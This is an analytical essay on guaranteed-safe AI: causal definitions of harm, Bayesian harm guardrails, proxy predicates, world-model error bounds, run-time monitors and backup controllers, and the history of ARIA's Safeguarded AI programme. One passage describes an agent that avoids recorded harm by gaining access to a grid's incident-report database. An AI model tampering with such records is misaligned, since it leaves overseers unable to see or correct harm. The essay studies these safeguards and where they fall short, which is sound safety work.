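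Checking for harm can also take a lot of computation. Beckers and colleagues proved that deciding whether an action caused harm under their definition is DP-complete, so the time required probably grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. They don't expect this to matter much in practice, because they think most models will be small or have helpful symmetries. Richens and colleagues are less optimistic, because even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

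### What counts as doing nothing

All these definitions require somebody to choose a baseline. Beckers and colleagues point out that whether a customer harms a waiter by not tipping seems to depend on the country, even though the causal structure and the money are the same. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly where people disagree. For a safety specification it is also a weakness, because whoever sets the baseline can change whether an AI system counts as causing harm without changing the system.

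Dalrymple's formula measures harm against a baseline of doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues think this is a bad default in medicine, because it implies that a doctor who refuses to treat anyone does no harm. Richens and colleagues agree that the baseline shouldn't be universal. When a doctor withholds a treatment that clinical guidelines require, they would compare the result with what that treatment would have produced. For a passer-by with no duty of care, they would compare it with no treatment. A grid controller seems closer to the doctor, since people rely on it to act.

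"Doing nothing" is ambiguous for a system that is already in charge. Suppose a controller has run the power grid for a year, and its mistakes harm somebody on one day in 100. If doing nothing means sending no commands, the grid might soon black out and harm everyone the controller's mistakes could have harmed, in which case the risk counted against the controller is zero. If it means handing over to human operators who would have kept those people safe, the counted risk is 1 in 100, which is 100 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. The baseline could also be a world in which the controller was never installed, but modellers would then have to simulate the past year without it.

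Under the first reading, switching the controller off becomes more dangerous as the operators lose practice and the backup equipment ages, so the formula counts less of the harm the controller does. Developers could avoid this by naming a specific fallback, such as a simpler backup controller, and writing its behaviour into the world model. They would then have to keep the fallback working, because otherwise the comparison would be with something that no longer exists.

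### A policy that changes who dies

A do-nothing baseline also rules out some policies that save many lives. Suppose an AI system takes over the traffic signals in a city of a million people and cuts road deaths from 1,000 a year to 100. The 100 who die would all have lived under the old signals. The counted risk is therefore 1, which is 10,000 times the limit.

It would hardly help if most of the 100 would have died anyway, because one new victim is enough. If each death independently has a probability $q$ of being that of a new victim, the chance of at least one new victim is about $100q$, so $q$ must be below one in a million to keep that chance below one in 10,000. Traffic can't meet that standard, because holding a light for two extra seconds changes which cars meet at the next junction. Almost any change to the signals will therefore change who dies, even if the number of deaths stays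 the same.

A defender of the formula can point to a similar case where it gives the answer most people want. Beckers and colleagues discuss a hospital that could kidnap a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. The formula forbids this because Billy would otherwise have been unharmed. It also forbids the new traffic signals for the same reason.

Other definitions give different answers about the signals. If the measure from Richens and colleagues counts each life as 1 and is summed over people, the policy has a benefit of 1,000 and a harm of 100. They give harm an extra weight $\lambda$, so the policy beats doing nothing if $1000 > (1+\lambda)\times 100$, or $\lambda < 9$. In the drug example, they considered values of $\lambda$ as high as 100. Under the definition that Beckers and colleagues use, failing to act can also be a cause. If everyone's default is to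 stay alive, keeping the old signals harms 1,000 people and changing them harms 100. But in the organ case, they set the patients' default at their current state of health, so letting them die harms nobody. Applying that default to the road victims would reverse the result.

The hospital singles out Billy, whereas the signals lower the risk for the city as a whole. Beckers and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people find it especially troubling to concentrate a risk on one victim. A specification could reflect this by requiring that no individual's *probability* of harm rises above what it would have been under the baseline. If everyone shares the traffic risk equally, each resident's yearly chance of dying falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, so the policy passes. Billy's chance of dying rises to nearly 1, so the organ harvest fails. However, this rule can't distinguish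 the two treatments, because both cut a patient's risk of death from 50% to 20%.

Dalrymple offers the formula only as an example of what a specification might require, so these results don't count against the whole programme. They do suggest that the formula suits small systems that can avoid harming anyone new, and that it would block many public policies.

### Letting a neural network decide

The causal definitions still need a description of what makes one outcome worse than another. At level 4, a neural network trained on examples of harm labeled by people provides it, and the formula uses the network's output wherever "Harmed" appears. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this approach for concepts that are hard to specify by hand.

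A proof about such a formula is a proof about what the network will report. The link to real harm is a simple inequality:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{network reports harm}) + P(\text{harm that the network misses}).$$

The verifier bounds only the first term on the right. If that bound is one in 10,000 per day but the network misses a harm on one day in 1,000, the real risk could be as high as 11 in 10,000. Developers can estimate the second term only by testing, and the estimate applies only to trajectories like those they tested. The guarantee therefore depends partly on testing, which guaranteed-safe AI was meant to improve on.

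False alarms can be dangerous too, because the network also evaluates the do-nothing trajectory. If it wrongly predicts that a resident would have been harmed without the AI system, the formula will not count any harm the system does to that resident.

More training data may not remove these errors. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data about human preferences don't determine a unique reward function, even with unlimited data, and that many learning methods are highly sensitive to assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects what they want. The learned function is also usually impossible to interpret, so an auditor can't read it to find what it omits. Level 5 is meant to fix this by having AI systems write the definition in parts that humans can audit.

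### Estimating harm under many theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before the AI system takes it and blocks the action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. The approach avoids relying on a single model or a single reading of the word "harm". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" as a safer path, cites the paper.

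Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the available data, and one unknown member has the correct theory. Taking a vote is risky because the correct member may be in the minority. Listening only to the most pessimistic member is safe, but it may block everything. The guardrail therefore weights each theory $\tau$ by its posterior probability $P(\tau\mid D)$, which is how plausible the theory is after taking account of the data $D$. For a proposed action in context $x$, it finds the theory $\tilde\tau$ that maximises

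$$P(\tau\mid D)\;P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D),$$

where $H=1$ means that harm occurs. It then uses the probability of harm under $\tilde\tau$ as its estimate.

Suppose three theories predict what will happen if the grid controller reroutes power through an old line:

| Theory | Plausibility at first | Plausibility after more data | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line is sound | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
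| The line is worn | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.02 |
| The line is about to fail | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

At first, multiplying each theory's probability by the probability of harm under that theory gives 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.005. The third theory has the largest product, so the guardrail uses that theory's harm probability, 0.5, as its estimate and blocks the action. A probability-weighted average over the theories would have been 0.0077, which is below a 1% threshold and would have allowed the action. After more data, the first theory has the largest product, the estimate falls to 0.001, and the guardrail allows the action.

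By the theorem, the true probability of harm is at most the guardrail's estimate once there is enough data. If the data are independent samples from the same distribution, and the true theory $\tau^*$ started with a positive probability, it eventually becomes the most plausible theory. The product of plausibility and predicted harm is at least as large for $\tilde\tau$ as for $\tau^*$. Since $\tilde\tau$ is no more plausible than $\tau^*$, it must predict at least as much harm.

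However, the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. If the line is in fact worn and the data have been misleading so far, the guardrail's final estimate of 0.001 is twenty times too low, and the calculation would not show the error. An AI system that acts on the world also changes the data it later receives, so the samples usually won't be independent. Bengio and colleagues derive other bounds for that case, which hold only with a certain probability and become looser as that probability rises.

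A standard fact about Bayesian learning explains why these bounds can be loose. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the plausibility of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its starting value. If that starting value was at least one in 1,000 and $\delta$ is 1%, a cautious guardrail can ignore only theories less plausible than one in 100,000. It blocks an action if any of the remaining theories predicts disaster.

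The approach requires a process that produces data about harm, but it does not require developers to write down a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues leave this process to future work. They assume that people have specified harm, perhaps in ordinary language, and that the theories cover the different ways of interpreting that specification. Under one theory, a night without heating might count as harm, while under another only illness would.

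The proof also assumes that the theories make different predictions about the data. This assumption fails when two theories predict the same observations but define harm differently. Suppose a lenient reading of harm has a plausibility of 0.8 and gives an action a 1% probability of harm, while a strict reading has a plausibility of 0.2 and gives it 3%. The products are 0.008 and 0.006, and the guardrail uses the estimate with the larger product, which is 1%. If the strict reading is correct, that estimate is too low, and more data of the same kind will not correct it. The data can distinguish the two readings only if they include human judgements of what is harmful, as the data for a learned predicate do.

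An agent could also target those judgements or records. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that reaches unusual states in which the system records no harm although harm has occurred. In the case of a grid, the agent might do this by gaining access to the database of incident reports.

### Proxies and conservative predicates

Whichever method people use, the resulting predicate will probably be a proxy for harm, so Goodhart's law applies once a system optimises against it.

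Selection alone can make an accurate proxy unreliable. Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidate controllers, of which 100 are safe and 9,900 are harmful. A predicate passes all the safe ones and catches 98% of the harmful ones, so it approves 100 safe controllers and 198 harmful ones. About two thirds of the approved controllers are harmful, although the predicate classifies about 98% of the candidates correctly. Training a controller until it passes could make this worse, because the training may push it towards the cases that the predicate gets wrong.

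Dalrymple and colleagues describe "conservative" predicates, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary, and so need not match harm exactly. If every trajectory that contains harm also violates the predicate, an upper bound on the probability of a violation is also an upper bound on the probability of harm. Optimising against such a predicate can't produce harm that it misses. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence that resembles a known pathogen, including many harmless ones. This would reliably prevent it from making those pathogens, but not dangerous sequences that resemble none of them.

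A conservative rule addresses Goodhart's law only if it covers every harm the system could cause, including harms nobody has seen before. That is easier to establish than an exact definition of harm, because the rule can also forbid harmless outcomes. It may still be very hard for a capable system with many ways of affecting the world. A broad rule can also prevent useful work. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a rule that the system should have no incentive to influence any part of the external world, but a grid controller that obeyed it couldn't do its job.

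A broad predicate can even make the harm formula less safe. Suppose the modellers define "Harmed" as losing power for at least a minute, reasoning that nobody is harmed by the grid without losing power. During a storm, a house would lose power for two minutes if the controller did nothing. Instead, the controller's action leaves the house without power for two days, and the resident dies. The resident counts as harmed in both trajectories, so the formula misses the death, which an exact definition would have counted.

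The modellers can fix this by using two predicates, a broad one for what happens under the AI system and a narrow one for what would have happened without it. The resident then counts as harmed under the controller because the power was off for more than a minute. Under the baseline, the resident counts as unharmed because a two-minute power cut would not have injured anyone. But the controller now fails whenever a storm causes a brief power cut that it could not have prevented, even if nobody gets hurt.

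## What the specification inherits from the world model

A safety specification can forbid only what the world model can represent. Suppose the model of a power grid includes generators, lines, batteries and customers, but not air quality. During a cold spell, the controller runs a diesel generator beside a school for a week, and the children breathe the fumes. The modelled trajectory is the same whether or not the fumes reach the children, so every predicate has the same value in both cases. The specifiers could limit the hours the generator runs, but only if somebody had already thought of the fumes.

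If the model omits a cause, specifiers can still write the rule they want, but the proven risk will be too low. Suppose the model includes the hospital's power supply but not the fact that the hospital's backup generator gets its start signal over the same data network as the controller's commands. A proof of the hospital rule can be valid and still leave out the power loss that may follow if the controller floods the network.

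In their Definition 3.1, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. Where feasible, the model should also overapproximate these effects conservatively, allowing more behaviour than can really occur so that the proof still covers what does occur. The hospital rule makes the data network relevant, so the model must cover it. But if the specification has no clause about air, the fumes aren't relevant to it, and a model without air meets the definition. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple goes further and asks for models of "all the causal pathways" by which a system may cause harm, but he gives no test for whether a list of pathways is complete.

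His plan at least lets the list grow. It provides a language in which experts can add new kinds of things and join models from different fields, rather than fixing in advance what the world contains. For example, a lockdown in an epidemic model could change electricity demand in a power grid model. This should help with causes that specialists in a neighbouring field have already modelled, but it's less clear that it helps with causes nobody has modelled.

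Such gaps occur even in systems that experts have studied closely, such as Wi-Fi. As *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) recounts, researchers proved in 2005 that the Wi-Fi handshake, in which a device and a router agree on a key, produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure provided a number called a nonce never repeats. Yet an attacker who replayed one handshake message could make a device reinstall the same key and reset its nonces. This violated the encryption proofs' assumption, and the handshake proof did not rule it out because it did not model the installation of the key. A later paper, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, presented the first model detailed enough to detect the attack.

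*Containment Verification* (2026), which verifies the boundary through which an AI agent acts, reports the same limit. Its proofs cover only properties expressible in terms of the agent's modelled actions and the system's state. They don't cover timing, hardware behaviour or side channels (unintended leaks, for instance through power use). They also don't cover truthfulness or manipulation, because the model leaves out the meaning of what the AI system writes. Such a checker could restrict an agent to emailing approved addresses, but it couldn't stop the agent from deceiving the people who read the emails.

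### From black-box simulators to physics

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if built. At level 0 there is no model, and the assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, usually a neural network that predicts what happens next. Its state may be a long list of unnamed numbers, so an auditor can't tell whether any of them represents fumes. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or predicted dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates.

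Levels 2 and 3 use probabilistic causal models, in which the variables have names and an expert can see what affects what. At level 2, a machine-learning system generates the models, and people test whether the system assigns enough probability to models that scientists have proposed. At level 3, experts audit the models in full.

Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, meaning that the model allows, in simplified form, everything those laws allow. Dalrymple and colleagues think current physics is completely accurate in some domains, so the specification would need an extra clause forbidding the system from leaving those domains. They expect the computation to be immense, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that models with formal guarantees, including sound abstractions of physics, are still hard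 to build.

Level 5 also has no world model, but it requires the specification to hold in every possible world. The earlier rule against ordering a generator to exceed its rated output can meet that standard, but "the hospital has power" can't, because in some possible worlds a meteorite hits the substation.

Developers can mix levels of rigor, with a rigorous model of the sensors and a looser one of the customers. They also have to choose how much detail to include. A coarser model often makes a specification easier to write and verify, but its predictions may be less accurate. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research on learned models whose abstraction error can be measured, which would let developers see how much accuracy they lose by simplifying. The paper describes a general method for building such models as a goal researchers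 have not yet reached.

### People as a set of possible behaviours

Many world models will have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable, and they point out that such a model would be a generally intelligent AI system. They suggest modelling people nondeterministically instead, so that the guarantee has to hold for every behaviour in a set, as with the unknown fault rate.

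Giving a set of possible human behaviours without assigning them probabilities reflects what modellers don't know, but it can prevent the verifier from approving useful actions. Suppose that after a storm the controller has to switch 50 power lines back on, and the specification limits the probability of electrocuting anyone to one in 10,000. Repair workers occasionally go back for a forgotten tool, and residents occasionally move a fallen cable. A set wide enough to include these behaviours includes, for each line, the case in which somebody is holding it when the power returns. Harm is certain in that case, so the verifier can't approve switching on even one line. The only command it can prove safe is to leave all 50 off.

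The modellers could assume that nobody touches a line once the crew has reported it clear. All 50 lines then pass, but the model no longer includes everything people do. As a compromise, they could allow the dangerous behaviour with a probability of at most one in a million per line. The total risk is then at most 50 in a million, which is within the limit. However, they would need roughly three million past switchings without an accident to be 95% confident in the one-in-a-million figure. Even then, people may behave differently once an automatic system restores power faster than they expect.

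Crowds are easier to handle than individuals. Suppose 10,000 households each draw 2 kilowatts on average, with a standard deviation of 2 kilowatts, and behave independently. Total demand then averages 20 megawatts with a standard deviation of only 0.2 megawatts, so it will almost never leave the range from 19 to 21 megawatts. Independence fails if everyone switches on a 3-kilowatt kettle at half-time in a football match, but this adds at most 30 megawatts, which the operator can keep in reserve. Planning for this worst case is expensive, but the controller can still do something useful.

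Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) accepts that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual actions that don't average out. She also considers it unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. A commenter on her post asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. It's hard to see how one could be useful, because a set that includes every way a reader might respond to a message includes responses where the reader does something terrible, so no message would be provably safe.

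### How errors in the model add up

A model can also be wrong about the things it does include. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound in a footnote. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps, and at each step the model has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. The probability that it is right at every step is then at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

A controller that provably meets the specification in the model therefore meets it in reality with at least this probability.

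| Error per step, $\epsilon$ | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, the bound falls to 37% over 10,000 steps. Keeping the total error over 1,000 steps to one in 10,000 requires an $\epsilon$ of about $10^{-7}$, because the total is close to $n\epsilon$ when it is small. If the grid controller acts once a second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. Keeping the same total over a whole day requires an $\epsilon$ of about $1.2\times10^{-9}$.

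These errors come on top of the risk that the specification permits. If the proof bounds the probability of a violation in the model at $p$, the bound for the real world is

$$p + 1-(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $p$ and $\epsilon$ both at $10^{-4}$, this comes to about 9.5% over 1,000 steps, nearly all of it from the model. If stakeholders negotiated $p$ down to one in a million, the result would hardly change.

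The bound is pessimistic because it counts every error in the model as a violation of the specification. Most errors will be harmless, such as a slightly wrong forecast of demand. But developers can't assume that the errors are random, because training inside a model rewards actions that work well in the model, and some of those will work well there only because the model is wrong about them.

$\epsilon$ is also hard to estimate. Engineers would need about 30 million steps without an error to be 95% confident that it is below $10^{-7}$. At one step a second, that would take nearly a year, and conditions would have to stay the same throughout. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, warns that probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events and are hard to combine in larger systems that mix AI with traditional software.

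Modellers can reduce $\epsilon$ by making the model more conservative. A model that returns a set of possibilities is wrong only when what happens falls outside the set, so a wider set is wrong less often. In the storm example, the widest set is almost never wrong, but it allows no useful action. The narrow set allows every line to be switched on, but it is wrong whenever a worker goes back for a tool. The feasibility of guaranteed-safe AI in a given domain depends largely on whether there is a set in between that is wide enough to trust and still allows useful actions.

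### The dispute over feasibility

Critics think that no such set exists in the domains that matter most, or that nobody could construct one soon. Ammann replies mainly to two of them, Andrew Dickson, who wrote *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library.

Dickson begins with the fact that proofs apply to symbols. Engineers formally checked the design of the onboard computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, which ruled out certain design errors. The check did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. Proving anything about physical outcomes requires a model of the relevant part of the world, and Dickson argues that nobody can build one for most serious AI threats.

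His main example is a DNA synthesiser that comes with a proof that it won't make anything harmful. He thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need data on the body's starting state, and when scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Predicting effects on society is no easier, because a chatbot's developer can't know who will repeat an answer, or to whom, and so can't know which minds to model.

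In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects to the whole framework because developers still have to show that the world model matches the world: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather they spent the time listing the threats that worry them and asking directly whether each one is real.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this, and reply that a model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This is right in principle, and it answers the objection that a guarantee requires false certainty. But as the storm example shows, if knowledge is poor enough, the guarantee becomes too weak to permit anything.

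Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a model accurate enough for carrying out a dangerous plan may not be accurate enough for guaranteeing safety.

A safety proof has to account for every route, whereas a planner needs to know only one that works and can adjust it along the way.

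Proponents' last reply is that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because outsiders can then challenge those beliefs. But they may still not be good enough to support a risk figure of one in 10,000.

Ammann adds that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. A model that only puts an upper limit of 50 degrees on the temperature can be correct without predicting the temperature itself, and it doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. How much this helps depends on whether small uncertainties shrink or grow. In the earlier frequency example, the controller halves any deviation each second, so a rough initial measurement does no harm. If an uncertainty instead doubles at every step, a measurement accurate to one part in a million is useless after 20 steps,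 and one a thousand times more accurate is useful for only ten steps more.

For biology, Ammann proposes a conservative test in place of a simulated body. Scientists would check each protein that a virus codes for against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether the pair could let the virus into a cell. If no pair could, the virus can't infect a human. The test needs only a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane, though Ammann says that the full defence system she would build on it is too hard for current capabilities. The test would also forbid some useful gene therapies. It is a good answer to the claim that a whole-body simulation is necessary, but it covers only one pathway, so a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin, or for a virus that kills crops, could pass.

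Steve Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, proposes leaving biology out of the proof. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Engineers could plausibly model such a machine. The board would still have to judge what is safe for humans, and no theorem would cover that judgement.

Ammann also expects AI assistants to help experts write models much faster. There is evidence that she is right about the general pace of AI progress. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) reports that each new frontier model over a year had exceeded the expectations of ARIA's programme director. Faster modelling helps most where scientists already have the knowledge but lack the time to formalise it, since somebody still has to make any missing measurements.

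### Monitors, backup controllers and short horizons

The gatekeeper plan includes run-time monitors and a simpler backup controller as well as the world model. The backup is needed because switching the system off may be dangerous, as it would be for a car on a motorway.

Aircraft already use this arrangement. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a ground-collision avoidance system whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. Engineers need to verify the manoeuvre and the switch that triggers it, but not the complex controller that normally flies the plane.

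Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to verify even the backup in advance. Before each action, their method checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. They proved the architecture safe and applied it to groups of F-16 aircraft, where it prevented collisions even though the neural-network controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

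In the frequency example, suppose the grid is safe while its frequency stays within 0.5 hertz of the target. The backup controller halves the deviation each second, and changes in demand then add at most 0.1 hertz. From a deviation of 0.5, the backup therefore reaches at most 0.35, so it can recover from anywhere in the safe range. If the main controller proposes a command that would bring the deviation to 0.3 hertz before demand changes, the worst result is 0.4, and the checker allows it. A command leading to 0.45 could end at 0.55, so the checker refuses it and the backup acts instead. The backup can keep the grid within range because the previous check ensured that it was still there. By repeating this argument, engineers can cover an unlimited period while looking only one second ahead.

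This greatly reduces what the verifier has to prove about the main controller, but the calculation still depends on the model's assumption that demand never moves the frequency by more than 0.1 hertz in a second.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass again or move to a safe mode. If the period is short, uncertainties that double at every step have less time to grow, because each new check can start from fresh measurements. But covering a day takes about 86 approvals of 1,000 seconds each, and the errors in $(1-\epsilon)^n$ accumulate over all of them. A short horizon can also miss slow harms, such as wear on a transformer that fails months later, unless the specification limits the wear itself.

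Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's post, supports monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless" if developers really had a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", but it is weaker as a criticism of the design, because the proof shows that the system is safe only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong.

A monitor has to be very good to make up for a poor model. To turn an error rate of $10^{-4}$ per step into an effective rate of $10^{-7}$, the monitor and backup together would have to catch and correct 999 of every 1,000 errors in time. Engineers would have to establish that figure partly by testing. The monitor also can't detect a conflict over something the model doesn't predict. A model that omits air makes no predictions about it, so the fumes at the school would never trigger an alarm.

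The backup needs a specification too. For autonomous vehicles, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a full set of driving rules that applies in the modelled scenarios and a smaller core of safety rules that applies outside them. The backup's world model makes weaker assumptions, so it should remain valid when the main one fails. This works if the system can reach a safe state, such as a car stopped at the roadside. If a system has already released an organism or persuaded someone to do something dangerous, there may be no safe state for the backup to return to.

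Proponents concede part of the critics' case through their choice of problems. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted early applications to be in fields where scientists already understand the main processes, can measure them in enough detail, and can make predictions that don't depend too heavily on small differences in starting conditions. Ammann likewise recommends the approach for well-understood domains without chaotic dynamics, and argues that these include many valuable ones, such as electricity grids and supply chains. The 2026 version of the thesis still aims to model climate, epidemics and the economy, but says that verification there may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A consistent model of an epidemic would have no internal contradictions, which is useful to scientists, but it could still be wrong about how many people will die.

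## What the UK's Safeguarded AI programme has set out to specify

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million to find out whether people can write specifications for real systems and prove that the systems meet them. It began with power grids and supply chains. Since 2026 it has concentrated on computer security, where engineers already know how to write specifications that stand up to attack.

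### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple built the first thesis around three sceptical claims that he hoped to refute. The first was that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. In response, he planned a tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians could write models and specifications of their own systems. The second claim was that an AI system that provably met such a specification couldn't compete economically. To refute this, he wanted a controller, trained and tested in simulation, that had proven risk limits and still outperformed uncertified rivals. The third was that businesses would use mainstream AI anyway. Refuting that required an organisation to run a certified system in production.

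Specifying safety for one system, such as a power grid, would refute the first claim only in its most extreme form, that real-world safety can never be specified. Critics such as Dickson mostly doubt that anyone can specify safety for the gravest threats, like engineered viruses, and success with a power grid wouldn't resolve that doubt.

The criteria for choosing domains made the test easier still. A suitable problem had to be "known in principle", with the main science already settled. It also had to come in sizes from almost trivial to beyond current practice, so that teams could see how far the method scaled. Unreliability had to be the obstacle to using AI in the field, and existing controllers had to provide a baseline for comparison. Dalrymple also wanted automated control at the largest scales to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. His early candidates were electricity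 grids, supply chains, clinical trials and the allocation of radio channels in 5G phone networks. These criteria are sensible for a first demonstration, but they leave the disputed cases for later.

Dalrymple hoped that a demonstration in one narrow field would change what governments and companies thought possible. He modelled their choice as a game in which each player decides whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the period of greatest danger is over. The result depends on how many years this takes and how much of unconstrained AI's profit the players can earn in the meantime. He thought the players currently perceived these figures as 30 years and 3%, in which case nobody wants to cooperate. He expected a successful programme to change the perceived figures to about 13 years and 6%. The game would then be a stag hunt, in which each player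 does best by cooperating if the others do too.

The guaranteed systems would eventually also help defend humanity against rogue AI by making society less vulnerable to attack. This use fits Dalrymple's criteria badly, because a hostile system that adapts to its opponents is not "known in principle" in the way a power grid is, and there is no existing controller to compare a defence with.

### What the first teams produced

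ARIA first funded 22 theory projects, which it says are meant to jointly produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham, for example, concerns certificates for temporal logic, the kind of language that can express "the hospital has power again within a minute". ARIA also expected to spend £14.2 million on the software platform and the tools for human review, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice to applicants. These teams are working on how to write specifications and leave open what any particular one should contain.

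The application teams were responsible for the content of the specifications. Nine received funding in April 2025, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Dalrymple had brought their funding call forward so that the needs of real users could shape the tools. In the first phase, the teams were to find out what users required and draft models and specifications by hand. Between two and four full teams would then use the finished tools.

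SAILS, one of these projects, studies how AI could improve the supply of medicines. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH lead it. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified the most promising uses for AI with guarantees. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This is useful groundwork, but ARIA's account includes no proven limit on any risk.

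As a simplified example of such a limit, suppose a warehouse restocks a medicine every week, and weekly demand averages 100 packs with a standard deviation of 10. If demand follows a normal distribution, starting the week with 138 packs keeps the probability of running out below one in 10,000. If the warehouse holds 1,000 such medicines, each with an independent risk of one in 10,000, the probability that at least one runs out in a given week is about 9.5%. Reducing that joint risk to one in 10,000 requires cutting the risk for each medicine to about one in 10 million, which takes 152 packs of each.

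Fourteen more packs of each medicine would not cost much, but the calculation now depends on the shape of the distribution more than five standard deviations above the average, where a supplier would have almost no data. A rumour of shortages could make every pharmacy double its order at once. Although "known in principle" describes the warehouse fairly well, the specifiers would still have to decide whether the limit applies to each medicine separately or to all of them together, and whether running out of a painkiller counts the same as running out of insulin.

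### Why the programme changed course

The 2024 plan reserved £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper workflow. The organisation would have worked in a secure environment, because Dalrymple thought a method for making AI systems meet any specification would also help people with harmful specifications. ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

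It then cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said he had come to expect frontier models to acquire many of the needed capabilities without ARIA's help. He had already thought he would probably select no team. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop the selection at once, and the chief executive agreed.

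ARIA next dropped the application strand's planned second phase for grids, supply chains and other physical systems, though it let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few. It gave a different reason this time. The strand was meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that carried much less risk than a general-purpose chatbot. This mattered most if developers kept the most dangerous models away from the public, and ARIA concluded that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that they might. A gatekeeper limits only the systems that people choose to put behind it, so it can't protect anyone from a model that others run without one.

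Neither decision came from a failed attempt to specify something. The decisions meant that the programme would not run the tests Dalrymple had designed for his second and third claims, at least for physical systems. It has therefore produced little evidence on whether certified controllers can compete with ordinary ones.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as its director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In the second thesis, dated May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. That removes the first thesis's main route to making advanced AI safe, and she turns instead to societal resilience, which means making the systems people depend on harder to break, whoever or whatever attacks them. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools, which are now meant for software and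 hardware as well as physical systems.

The 2024 plan already included resilience as the defence against rogue AI. Resilience is a more modest goal than the agreement, because a water company can install a verified component without waiting for other countries. But the component protects only against attacks that pass through it. The new plan does not directly limit what the most capable AI systems are built to do.

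Ammann's plan starts with computer security, where she sees an urgent need and where specifications have worked before. Dalrymple had already moved in this direction in November 2025, when his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems or air traffic control centres. These connections once used dedicated wires but now often run over the internet.

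### A specification that worked

This work is modelled on High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led it. As Ammann recounts in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, HACMS built formally verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, and expert red teams could not break it.

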